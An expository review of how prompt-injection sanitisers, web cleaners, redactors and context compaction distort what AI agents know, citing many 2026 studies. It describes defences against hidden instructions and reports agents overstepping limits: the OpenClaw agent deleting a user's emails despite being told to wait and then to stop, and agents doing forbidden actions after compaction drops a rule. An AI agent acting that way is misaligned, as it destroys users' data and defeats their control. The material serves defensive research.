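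Other sanitisers use cues that can lead them to delete more than instructions. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, which compares each sentence on a page with the user's request and with the other sentences. A separate model estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. SONAR then deletes the sentences that are incompatible with the request, along with closely related neighbours.

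Datta and colleagues report that this reduces successful attacks to nearly zero while the agents remain useful. But the rule could make the user's plan look better than it is, especially when the page gives strong reasons against it. If the user writes "install version 2", the warning "do not install version 2" contradicts the request, so SONAR might delete it along with the next sentence, which explains that version 2 erases files.

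One of the fixed rules in *SPILLWAY* (2026) replaces any claim that a payee's bank account has changed, together with the new account, because fraudsters often make that claim. Honest suppliers change banks too, so an agent behind this filter will tend to believe that old account details are still valid. That error may be acceptable, since a delayed payment usually does less harm than a stolen one. Another rule deletes text that addresses the agent about its task, along with everything after it in the same tool output. A polite note to AI assistants at the top of a page could therefore cause the filter to delete the rest of the page. The filter leaves a placeholder, so the agent can at least see that something is missing.

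*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sanitises the descriptions of the tools an agent can use. A language model rewrites each description as a neutral statement of what the tool does, without commands or urgency. But many tools have rules of use, such as "log in first" or "back up your data before running this". If the rewriting turns "you must back up your data" into "the tool modifies data", the agent still knows what the tool does but not that it must back up the data first.

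### Legal and financial wording

Contracts, regulations and company reports are full of phrases such as "the Company shall", which resemble orders. Pai (2026), in *PARSE*, suggests that a sanitiser like CommandSans may delete such wording by mistake. Pai explicitly presents this as a hypothesis, and neither Pai nor Das and colleagues tested CommandSans on such documents.

Pai measured what happens when a language model paraphrases a document to remove hidden instructions. The test used 122 excerpts from real company filings, regulations, medical abstracts, research papers and reports on software failures. Another model wrote the tasks and the attacks, and nobody checked them by hand. Paraphrasing lowered the share of tasks the agent completed from 91.8% to 82.8%, but barely changed the share of attacks that succeeded, from 25.4% to 24.6%. One filing stated that a division's sales had risen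 by $116.9 million to $380.1 million, with 56.6% of the increase coming from organic growth. The paraphrase mentioned only "substantial revenue growth" from organic expansion and acquisitions. An agent can't calculate a growth rate from that, and if it guesses, it has the same problem that Deversi and colleagues' participants had with vague ranges.

PARSE, Pai's own sanitiser, tries to avoid such losses. A language model first identifies the document's field and judges how much of the text gives instructions. If little of it does, PARSE just paraphrases the document, as it did for 59% of documents. Otherwise, it scores how likely each sentence is to be an attack and lists the document's facts. It then rewrites the suspicious sentences, with a requirement to keep every listed fact, and checks the result. With PARSE, agents completed 86.9% of their tasks and attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time.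 The reduction in attacks is suggestive but not established, because it doesn't pass the stricter threshold Pai uses to account for comparing seven conditions with the baseline.

Pai's figures are also some evidence that legal wording need not confuse a sanitiser. On a scale from 0 to 1, PARSE gave genuine sentences with words such as "shall" or "must" an average suspicion score of 0.022, compared with 0.018 for other genuine sentences. None of the 104 sentences with such words reached 0.6, the level at which PARSE rewrites heavily. But PARSE gives its model information about which field the document comes from, which CommandSans lacks, so CommandSans could have a higher error rate.

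### The biases side by side

The table shows how each filter is expected to bias an agent that doesn't account for it. Each direction of bias is an inference from the filter's rule, since the measurements cover only what the filters delete and how many tasks agents then complete.

| Filter | Deletion cue | Text likely to be lost | Resulting lean in belief | Measured or reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
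| jusText, Readability, Trafilatura | Short, full of links, repeated, or outside the article | Warnings, corrections, retraction banners, dates | Claims seem more reliable and more current than they are | Reasoned; the measured errors are for whole pages |
| Privacy Filter | Resembles personal data or a password | Names, dates, hashes | No general direction; more guessing where the details matter | Masking errors measured; harm to answers measured with another masker |
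| CommandSans | Instruction to an AI system | Honest guidance for agents | The agent seems to have more freedom than it has | Reasoned; no clear cost measured on harmless tasks |
| PISanitizer | Draws attention from a model told to obey | Steps and orders in manuals | Procedures seem shorter and less strict | Reasoned; no loss measured on documents with few instructions |
| SONAR | Conflicts with the user's request | Objections and the reasons for them | The user's plan seems sounder than it is | Reasoned |
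| *SPILLWAY* | Addresses the agent, or reports a payee's new account | Genuine new bank details, and text that follows a note to the agent | Old account details seem valid | Reasoned |
| VIGIL | Commands and urgency in tool descriptions | Prerequisites and precautions | Tools seem safer and simpler to use | Reasoned |
| Paraphrasing | None; it rewrites everything | Exact figures | Depends on how the agent fills in the vague wording | Loss of completed tasks measured |
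| PARSE | Sentence scored as a likely attack | Directions that it doesn't list as facts | Rules seem weaker than they are | Smaller loss of completed tasks measured; lean reasoned |

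## What do agents do when a summary drops a rule?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that the same workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the summarising of older context. She believed the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

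This is the user's own diagnosis and may be incomplete. The compaction she blames came before she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but her screenshot shows the agent still issuing deletion commands after those messages. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, but hadn't yet worked out that part.

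Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction can cause this kind of failure. They gave an inbox and a similar instruction to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program running the agent compacted it. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%).

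When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A likely reason is that some summaries had changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In Wang and colleagues' example session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

### Why summaries leave out rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how compaction usually works. When the history fills most of the context window, typically 90–95%, the program asks the model to summarise its work so far. The program then discards the history and starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to continue. At the next compaction, the model summarises a context that begins with the old summary, so anything the first summary left out stays out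 unless somebody says it again.

The model has to write the summary before it knows what the user will ask for next, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out. *KVMem* (2026) expresses the consequence in symbols. If $C(H)$ is the summary of a history $H$, there can be two histories with

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2,$$

and an agent that sees only the summary can't tell which of them it came from. Suppose one user asked for suggestions and another asked for deletions, and both summaries read "Task: clear out promotional emails". The agent has no basis for treating the two users differently, so if it starts deleting, it wrongs one of them.

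Any detail can disappear this way, but rules are at particular risk. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. The researchers extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary contained them. Consistent with this explanation, the summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

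Another experiment used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The task has three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on top of the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

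A rule's absence from the summary doesn't prove that compaction caused a violation. In these runs, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, and a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in the summary. The inbox experiment is better evidence because the agent had obeyed the rule until compaction.

### The same request before and after compaction

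*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across nine tasks and seven models. Each episode begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work fills the context, and then the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks whether the agent's action has the forbidden effect, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model. Each model ran each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The table shows how often the agents did the forbidden thing in the three main conditions.

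| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen attributes this to the summary, which presents the pending task as normal and omits the rule. But DeepSeek had 16 violations after compaction and 10 without the rule, each out of only 27 episodes, so the difference could be chance.

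On five of the models, Chen had a judge model check whether each compacted context still contained the rule. The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. These figures combine ordinary compaction with episodes in which planted text encouraged the loss of the rule. A panel of three judges found almost the same split, 0% and 40%, on a set of 81 compaction episodes.

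Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given the whole history of about 5,900 tokens. With a summary that lacked the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to zero. This rules out some other flaw in the summaries that lacked the rule as the cause of the violations.

The effect was much larger for company-specific rules than for general safety norms. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on average for five company rules, such as writing emails only in English or asking for approval above a spending limit. For four safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, it raised them by only 6 points. Models learn in training to refuse many harmful requests, so they can refuse them without a reminder, but they don't learn that a particular company deploys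 only to one region. A developer who tests a compacted agent by asking for social security numbers may therefore conclude that all its rules survived compaction.

A rule can also lose force while it is still in the context. Chen cites a study by Gamage in which prohibitions weakened as a conversation grew longer, which Gamage attributes to the model's attention spreading over more text. Length alone did no visible harm in Chen's experiment, but the histories there were short. It also did no visible harm in the inbox experiment, where the agent obeyed in contexts of up to 100,000 tokens. Better attention to the context could help with a rule that is still there, but it can't restore one that the summary left out.

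Chen's experiment deliberately asked for very short summaries, so its 30% is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88% and cut the violation rate from 28% to 7%. Real summaries are usually longer, but they also have to cover much longer histories. In Wang and colleagues' larger set of tests, the better compactors kept about 90% of rules from 10,000-token histories of one agent's work, but far fewer from 100,000-token ones. On average, only 17% of rules survived across their main tests.

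Some of that loss may be an artefact of how the test histories were built. Wang and colleagues made many of the long ones by joining separate conversations, so a model could reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied. But retention was also low in coding sessions that they left whole, where no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the rules from the original requests.

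### The summariser and the agent

GLM-5.1 both wrote the summaries and acted on them, so either role could explain why it looks like the safest model in the table. To separate the two roles, Chen had three models write summaries for one another, using only the company rules. Each percentage in the next table comes from 15 episodes.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
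| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries from either of the other summarisers. Its lower rate with its own summaries comes from what it puts in them, not from greater caution when it acts. The violation rate depends mostly on the summariser but also on the agent, so Chen's conclusion that the summariser and not the agent determines violations is mostly right. Averaged over agents, the rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on the summariser. Averaged over summarisers, it ranges from 29% to 55% depending on the agent.

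If a developer tests an agent's obedience and then switches to a cheaper model for the summaries, they need to test the agent again, even though the agent hasn't changed.

The choice of summariser matters more in long sessions because losses accumulate. In Chen's experiment, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) measured how many safety rules survived repeated compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compacted 20 sets of instructions and notes that developers had written for AI agents, using the prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It had to halve the text while keeping every safety rule. After one round, 53% of the safety rules were left, and after five rounds, 10% were.

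If every round had kept 53%, only 4% would have been left after five, so the later rounds lost a somewhat smaller share than the first. The scoring may exaggerate the loss because Zerhoudi and colleagues cut each output to its token limit before counting. A rule near the end of an overlong summary therefore counted as lost even if the model had kept it.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The program copies the rules into a separate store that compaction doesn't touch, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still in force in the new context. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a per cent of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents refuse more legitimate requests. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule,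 compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

Some programs already protect the system message, the part of the context that holds the developer's general instructions for the agent. When Chen put the rules there, compaction caused no extra violations. It raised violations by 50 points when the same rules came from the user, 45 when they came from a memory entry and 33 when they came from a tool's output. But a user who gives an instruction halfway through a session usually can't edit the system message, so the program has to recognise the instruction as a rule and save it.

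Wang and colleagues automated this step. A small model reads each user message and adds any rule it finds to a list, which the program attaches to every later summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, one of which obeyed the rule, the list raised obedience from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Because the small model reads only what the user writes, it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opened.

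Rules are also hard to recognise when they don't look like orders. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" states a fact, but an agent that prescribes drugs has to treat it as a prohibition. When Zerhoudi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to sort lines by type, it recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as facts. Recognition rose to 90% when they asked instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe.

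A forged message can lead an agent to break even a correctly pinned rule. When a message in the recent context falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as one that messages can't override only reduced violations to 10%. Chen argues that the problem will remain as long as the operator's authority is just more text in the context, because the model can't reliably tell a real update from a forged one. But an agent that ignored all updates would keep following instructions after users had changed their minds. For example, an instruction to wait would have been out of date once Yue had approved a list of deletions.

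Pinning also can't correct the rest of the summary. It restores "wait for approval", but the agent may still read a few lines earlier that its job is to delete emails.

### When the agent loses evidence instead

Deleting what an agent has read has quite different effects from deleting its instructions. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) removed parts of coding agents' histories at random. They tested two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 100 real software problems. Each agent attempted every problem once with each of 42 ways of deleting and five times with its history intact, for a total of 9,400 runs.

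The program deleted text from the agent's own reasoning, from the output of its tools (such as the contents of a file it had opened), or from both. In half of the configurations, it waited two turns, which gave the agent a chance to use the text first, and in the rest it deleted the text before the agent could see it. It either replaced the whole passage with a one-line notice or removed scattered tokens and left the remaining text with a notice.

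Deleting old reasoning did no measurable harm, but deleting tool output could do harm, depending on when and how it was deleted. The table shows how many of the 100 problems Trae, one of the agents, solved. With nothing deleted, it solved about 75.

| Tool output deleted | Whole outputs, after two turns | Whole outputs, at once | Scattered tokens, after two turns | Scattered tokens, at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
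| 25% | 74 | 73 | 74 | 50 |
| 50% | 72 | 73 | 70 | 29 |
| 75% | 70 | 66 | 67 | 5 |
| 100% | 70 | 0 | – | – |

Across both agents and all kinds of deletion, the number of solved problems fell significantly in 5 of 42 comparisons with the delay and in 19 of 42 without it.

The agents coped mostly by rereading files, and they reopened a file 1.5 to 5 times as often when the program had deleted its contents as when it had kept them. The program chose which outputs to delete at random, so the deletion itself must have caused the difference. The rereading made the runs longer and undid the savings that usually motivate deletion. AI providers charge less for the part of a prompt that hasn't changed since the last request, and every deletion changes the prompt. Once the researchers accounted for this discount, deletion was not cheaper than leaving the history alone in any of the 42 delayed comparisons.

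If a filter deletes each output with probability $p$ before the agent sees it, an agent that keeps trying needs $1/(1-p)$ attempts on average to see it once. That is 33% more attempts at $p = 0.25$, 100% more at 0.5 and 300% more at 0.75. When the program deleted whole outputs at these rates, Trae's typical run was 29%, 111% and 350% longer. The closeness of the match is probably partly coincidence, because agents do other things besides reading and the runs stopped after 200 turns. But the results are consistent with an agent that repeats each request until an answer gets through.

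At $p = 1$, no answer reaches the agent. When all tool output and reasoning were deleted at once, Trae in every run requested the same directory listing repeatedly until it reached the limit.

Deleting scattered words from tool output at once did far more damage than replacing whole outputs with a notice. With half of the output deleted, Trae got stuck repeating an action in 67 of 100 runs, compared with 8 when whole outputs were replaced. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues saw that the agent sometimes mistook the fragments for a corrupted file and tried to repair it, though this is their interpretation of the runs they read, not an established cause. Both versions included a notice, so the difference isn't simply due to whether the removal was marked. An agent that gets only a notice knows it hasn't read the file, but if it also gets half the words, it may believe it has.

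### When looking again helps

A coding agent that has lost the contents of a file can read it again from disk, and it will soon find that it needs to, because it can't edit code without seeing it. This is probably why compaction does so little harm on coding benchmarks. Salle and colleagues varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the two models with the largest context windows that compacted regularly scored about the same throughout.

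When a summary drops a rule, the agent keeps working without it. The task may even get easier, because the agent no longer has to wait for approval or avoid the internet. It therefore has no reason to look for the rule, and often couldn't find it anyway, because the user stated it only in the conversation. The same is true of a decision that nobody wrote down. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that lost such a decision in compaction and then behaved differently, in a session that wasn't designed to cause this failure.

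Saving the full history doesn't solve this on its own. In one version of their experiment, Salle and colleagues saved the history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. The agents' scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.24 on one benchmark. The scores measured the finished work, so the test doesn't show whether the agents kept more rules. But an agent that doesn't suspect it has lost a rule is unlikely to search thousands of lines for it.

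It helps more if the program reloads the rule after every compaction without waiting for the agent to ask. OpenClaw told Yue afterwards that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule. Chen's results for memory entries suggest that the saved rule protects her only if the program puts it back into the context after each compaction.

The agent can also ask the user, who is the original source of the rule. Suppose half of all users who want suggestions for their inbox tell the agent to wait, and the summary keeps that instruction a quarter of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If the agent finds no such instruction in its summary, the probability that the user gave one is

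$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5} \approx 0.43$$

An agent that knew its summariser could drop a rule would ask the user before deleting anything, because answering takes a few seconds and a deleted email may be impossible to recover.

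## Should an agent reason about what was withheld?

The inbox agent had good reason to think about a missing instruction, because it could ask the user and a wrong guess would destroy emails. In other cases, thinking about missing text makes an agent's decisions worse or reveals what a redactor tried to hide. American courts have dealt with these dangers for decades. Much of the argument for reasoning about missing text comes from essays on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

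### The reporting rule as evidence

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the buyer raises their estimate for every such fact, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make them believe anything.

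Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has learned both the fact about the stamp and that this arguer, following some rule for what to mention, mentioned it. Suppose a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully says that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

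Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, calculates the probability under two reporting rules. If the speaker always reports those three flips, however they land, the three heads multiply the odds by 8 and the probability is 0.89. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the probability is 0.06.

In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky adds that the buyer's estimate of the probability of a diamond should rise while the arguer talks and fall when the arguer stops. Suppose there are four possible good signs. A box with a diamond has each sign with probability 2/3, an empty box has each with probability 1/3, and the arguer lists every sign the box has. A buyer who starts at even odds should estimate 0.69 on hearing the second sign. If the arguer then stops, the estimate should fall to 0.50, because a box with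 a diamond and an empty box are equally likely to have exactly two of the four signs.

Another commenter imagines an arguer who is killed by lightning before making the first point. That silence has nothing to do with the box, so it shouldn't lower the buyer's estimate. If lightning struck after the second sign in the example, the buyer's probability should stay at 0.69. An agent that reaches the end of a page therefore needs to know whether the author had finished or an input filter had cut the page short.

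An agent should still listen to partisans. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. Someone who knows a dispute well already knows the best points for their own side, so a true fact from an opponent still counts against that side. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one, so even a hired arguer's case is some evidence.

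Davis is more worried about listeners who are wrong about the speaker's selection rule. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, 10,000 flips will still produce about 100 tails. A speaker can list only those tails and make the coin look strongly biased towards tails to a listener who wrongly thinks the speaker is impartial. Comparing several speakers helps only if they select differently. If ten websites use the same cleaner, an agent that reads all ten will miss the same kind of sentence on each. Davis writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", and so recommends that people who can't avoid filtering make their rule known.

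### When the agent doesn't know the rule

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that knowing he should take the Monty Hall host's motives into account doesn't mean he can. The host might offer a switch to be generous, or because the contestant has already picked the prize.

An agent that doesn't know how its input was selected can partly compensate by averaging over the rules it considers possible. Suppose a speaker sees ten coin flips and reports three heads. The listener thinks it equally likely that the speaker picked three flips at random or reported all the heads and only the heads. Weighting each rule by how well it predicts the report gives a probability of 0.51 that the coin favours heads. The report would have been strong evidence if the listener knew the flips were picked at random, but doubt about the rule makes it nearly worthless. By averaging, the listener avoids a large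 error in either direction and learns that it needs another source.

Averaging requires a manageable list of rules, though. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) argues that with a rich enough list, the task becomes impossible even for a speaker whose rule is simple. A listener hears a series of statements and is supposed to meet four conditions:

1. It gives some probability to every rule by which a program could list statements.
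2. It believes the speaker is honest, so it is certain of any statement that the speaker makes.
3. Its probabilities for a statement and for the statement's negation never add up to more than 1.
4. A program can compute its probabilities.

Suppose the speaker seems to be listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As more statements fit this pattern, the listener's probability for it can pass 50%. The listener then expects the speaker to state every theorem eventually, and because it believes whatever the speaker says, it must already give each theorem a probability above 50%. By the third condition, every statement that the axioms refute gets less than 50%. A program that computed these probabilities could therefore tell provable statements from refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

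A reader replied that the difficulty comes from having to work out everything the speaker will ever say, and has little to do with filtering. Demski answered that Bayesian belief doesn't allow for consequences the listener hasn't worked out yet. He agreed that, as research, the result would be better framed as a limit on how a reasoner can learn about logic, but he still thought it was a problem for the Bayesian account of filtered evidence.

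The result matters little for an agent that reads pages through a web cleaner, because a page is finite and the agent mostly needs to know how often the cleaner deletes warnings. However, the result does rule out a general-purpose agent that handles every conceivable filter correctly.

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* (RationalDino, 2023) describes a more practical hard case, in which two political camps each have news sources of unknown reliability. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other's unbelievable, so either view supports itself and it is hard to tell when to switch. One commenter asked for a mathematical definition and a proof. Another suggested learning how each outlet works and, where possible, reading the law, court ruling or scientific paper itself. Reading the original avoids the filter, which is often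 easier than modelling it.

### Suspecting a harmless cleaner

The numbers in Davis's example of a listener who trusts too much also apply to one who trusts too little. If the speaker always reports flips 4, 6 and 9, but the listener suspects that the speaker reports only heads, the listener's estimate will be 0.06 instead of the correct 0.89.

An agent can make this mistake with packages. Suppose 60% of the packages in a registry are safe, and every unsafe package has a warning on its page. A harmless cleaner blanks out the notice area on a random half of the pages and marks the ones it changed. A package with a marked page still has a 60% chance of being safe, so the agent should install it when the stakes are equal.

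Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in four chance that the filter belongs to someone who profits from installations and blanks out every warning and nothing else. Its belief that a marked package is safe then falls to 0.47, and it declines to install it. It would do the same at any suspicion above one in five. Of every 100 packages, the agent rejects the 50 marked ones, 30 of which are safe. It scores 0.70, while an agent that never thought about the filter would install the marked packages and score 0.80.

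The agent's reasoning is correct given its suspicion, and experience with marked packages won't change its mind, because it never installs one. But it can learn from the unmarked pages. With the harmless cleaner, a fifth of all pages arrive with a visible warning, which the dishonest filter would never allow. A single visible warning therefore clears the cleaner, and ten pages have an 89% chance of including at least one. (A dishonest owner who let a few warnings through would also pass this test.)

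### Blanks in a confession

When two defendants stand trial together, one may have confessed to the police and named the other. If the one who confessed doesn't testify, the other can't cross-examine him. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the US Supreme Court barred such confessions from joint trials, even when the judge tells the jury to use them only against the person who confessed. *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987) allowed a confession from which the prosecution had removed every sign that the other defendant existed.

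In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a cruder redaction. Anthony Bell had confessed to a fatal beating and named Kevin Gray and another man, who later died. The detective reading the confession aloud said "deleted" or "deletion" in place of each name, so one answer became "Me, deleted, deleted, and a few other guys." The Court held, by five votes to four, that this redaction was too close to naming Gray.

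Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, gave three reasons. First, a juror who wonders whom the blank refers to need only look at the defendant in court, and can infer the reason for the blank from the judge's instruction not to use the confession against him. Second, the gap draws attention to the missing name and invites jurors to speculate. Third, a blank is a direct accusation, much as a name is. Breyer also notes that a juror who knows some criminal law would understand the blank immediately. In information design terms, an informed agent can undo this redaction because it knows the rule.

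Breyer suggested that the detective could have read out "Me and a few other guys" instead. Bell's real answer was "Me, Tank, Kevin and a few other guys", and Justice Scalia, dissenting, considered it more honest to show the deletions than to present an edited answer as complete. He also doubted that the blanks identified Gray, since there were two blanks and at least five people took part in the beating, but only one other defendant was on trial.

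Breyer recommended silent removal, which protects Gray. Scalia recommended marking the removal, which keeps the jury from mistaking an edited sentence for Bell's own words.

The Court returned to the subject in *Samia v. United States* (2023). Carl Stillwell had confessed to driving the van in which, he said, Adam Samia shot a woman. A federal agent told the jury that Stillwell had described a time when "the other person he was with" pulled the trigger. Samia objected that the jury could easily tell he was the other person. The prosecution had said in its opening statement that Samia fired from the passenger seat, and it presented evidence that the two men had coordinated their travel and lived together.

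The Court ruled 6–3 against Samia. Justice Thomas's majority opinion held that "other person" was not like an obvious blank or the word "deleted", and relied on the presumption that jurors follow instructions. It added that removing the other person altogether could have made Stillwell look like the killer. It also said that judges would have to hold long hearings before trial to rule out every inference from the rest of the evidence, and that in practice prosecutors would have to try the defendants separately or give up the confession.

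Justice Kagan, in dissent, found not "a lick of difference" between the effects of this confession and the one in *Gray*, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Jackson wrote in a separate dissent that the majority had turned the earlier cases "on their head", as quoted in Law360's *Justices Side With Gov't Over Use Of Redacted Confessions*. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits practical effect of Bruton's rule* (2023) reports that the dissenters took the majority to think the *Bruton* rule "should go".

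Kagan seems right about what readers infer. A neutral phrase doesn't invite them to guess, but the other evidence still pointed to Samia. The majority's argument depends more on historical practice and the burden of separate trials than on whether the jury could guess. Anyone who redacts files for an AI agent has the same problem. Writing "a customer" instead of "[name removed]" draws less attention, but it won't hide a customer whom the rest of the file identifies.

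### Marks that repeat the secret

AI assistants sometimes reveal a removed item by announcing that they removed it. In an example from *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026), a user asks an assistant to take a password out of a file before sharing it. The assistant deletes the password but adds a comment that quotes it and says it was removed. Zhang and colleagues use the term "revision trace" for any statement that the assistant removed, excluded or replaced something.

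Three public collections of conversations yielded 26,753 requests to revise an earlier draft, and 2,363 of the replies (8.8%) left such a trace. In the largest collection, 36.8% of replies left one when the user withdrew something, compared with 5.4% when the user replaced it.

Six models, including GPT-5.6, then did 100 writing tasks in which the user asked for an item and later withdrew it. The models worked either in a conversation or as agents with a folder of files. About half of the finished texts mentioned the edit (56.9% in conversations and 50.3% for agents). A model that saw only the finished text recovered the withdrawn item in 13.7% and 13.4% of cases, respectively.

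The reader recovered the item mostly because of the traces. It did so in 303 of the 1,239 texts. Deleting the sentence with the trace reduced that number to 24, while deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length reduced it only to 293. In a matched comparison, traces were also more common when the user first asked for the item and then withdrew the request (64.6% of texts) than when the user ruled it out from the start (35.6%).

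This differs from the jurors' guesswork in *Gray*, because many traces state the item. The wording makes a large difference. Where the withdrawn item was a password or similar credential, traces appeared in 52.8% of the texts, but only 1.4% of the texts identified the item, and the reader recovered none. For personal information, the reader recovered the item in 18.7% of cases. So a mark can show that something is missing without revealing it, provided that the mark doesn't describe the item too closely and the surrounding text doesn't reveal it.

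Instructions reduced the traces but did not eliminate them. Telling four of the models that the recipient would see the whole reply lowered the share of texts with traces from 59.8% to 36.4%. Telling them to return only the requested text, with no notes, lowered it from 59.7% to 27.5%. A program that deleted sentences about the edit cut recovery to 1.3% in conversations and 3.1% for agents, but it used a list of withdrawn items, which real software would first have to compile.

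### Correct, ask or reconstruct

An agent that knows something is missing can respond in three ways. It can adjust its confidence in the decision without settling on what the missing text said. It can seek the missing text by opening the original or contacting somebody who has it. Or it can guess what the text said and then use the guess or pass it on.

Reconstructing a missing line can lead an agent to count evidence twice, even when nobody objects to the reconstruction. The agent bases its guess on the visible text, what it knows about the filter, and its general knowledge. If it then treats the guess as something it has read, it counts that evidence again. It can avoid this by using the evidence once, to correct its confidence.

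With an honest cleaner, the agent should ask for the missing text when it can, because the cleaner's owner has no reason to withhold it. Otherwise, it should adjust its confidence using measured deletion rates. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked for similar information about the filters that doctors, lawyers and parents typically apply. With a privacy redaction, the agent may adjust its confidence and ask the data's owner for the least revealing answer that would be sufficient, but it shouldn't reconstruct what was removed. With a partisan source, it should ask for what was withheld and count an unexplained refusal as evidence.

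The cleaner described earlier silently deletes 20% of warnings. Installing a safe package gains 1, and installing an unsafe one loses 9. Of every 100 packages, 44 arrive without a warning, and 30 of those are safe. An agent that only corrects its confidence for the deletions declines all 44 and gains nothing. If it opens the original pages, it can install the 30 safe packages and gain 30, so checking is worthwhile if opening each page reduces that gain by less than 30/44, or about 0.68. If the filter is a sanitiser, though, the original may contain hostile commands, so a person or a model that can't take actions should read it instead of the agent.

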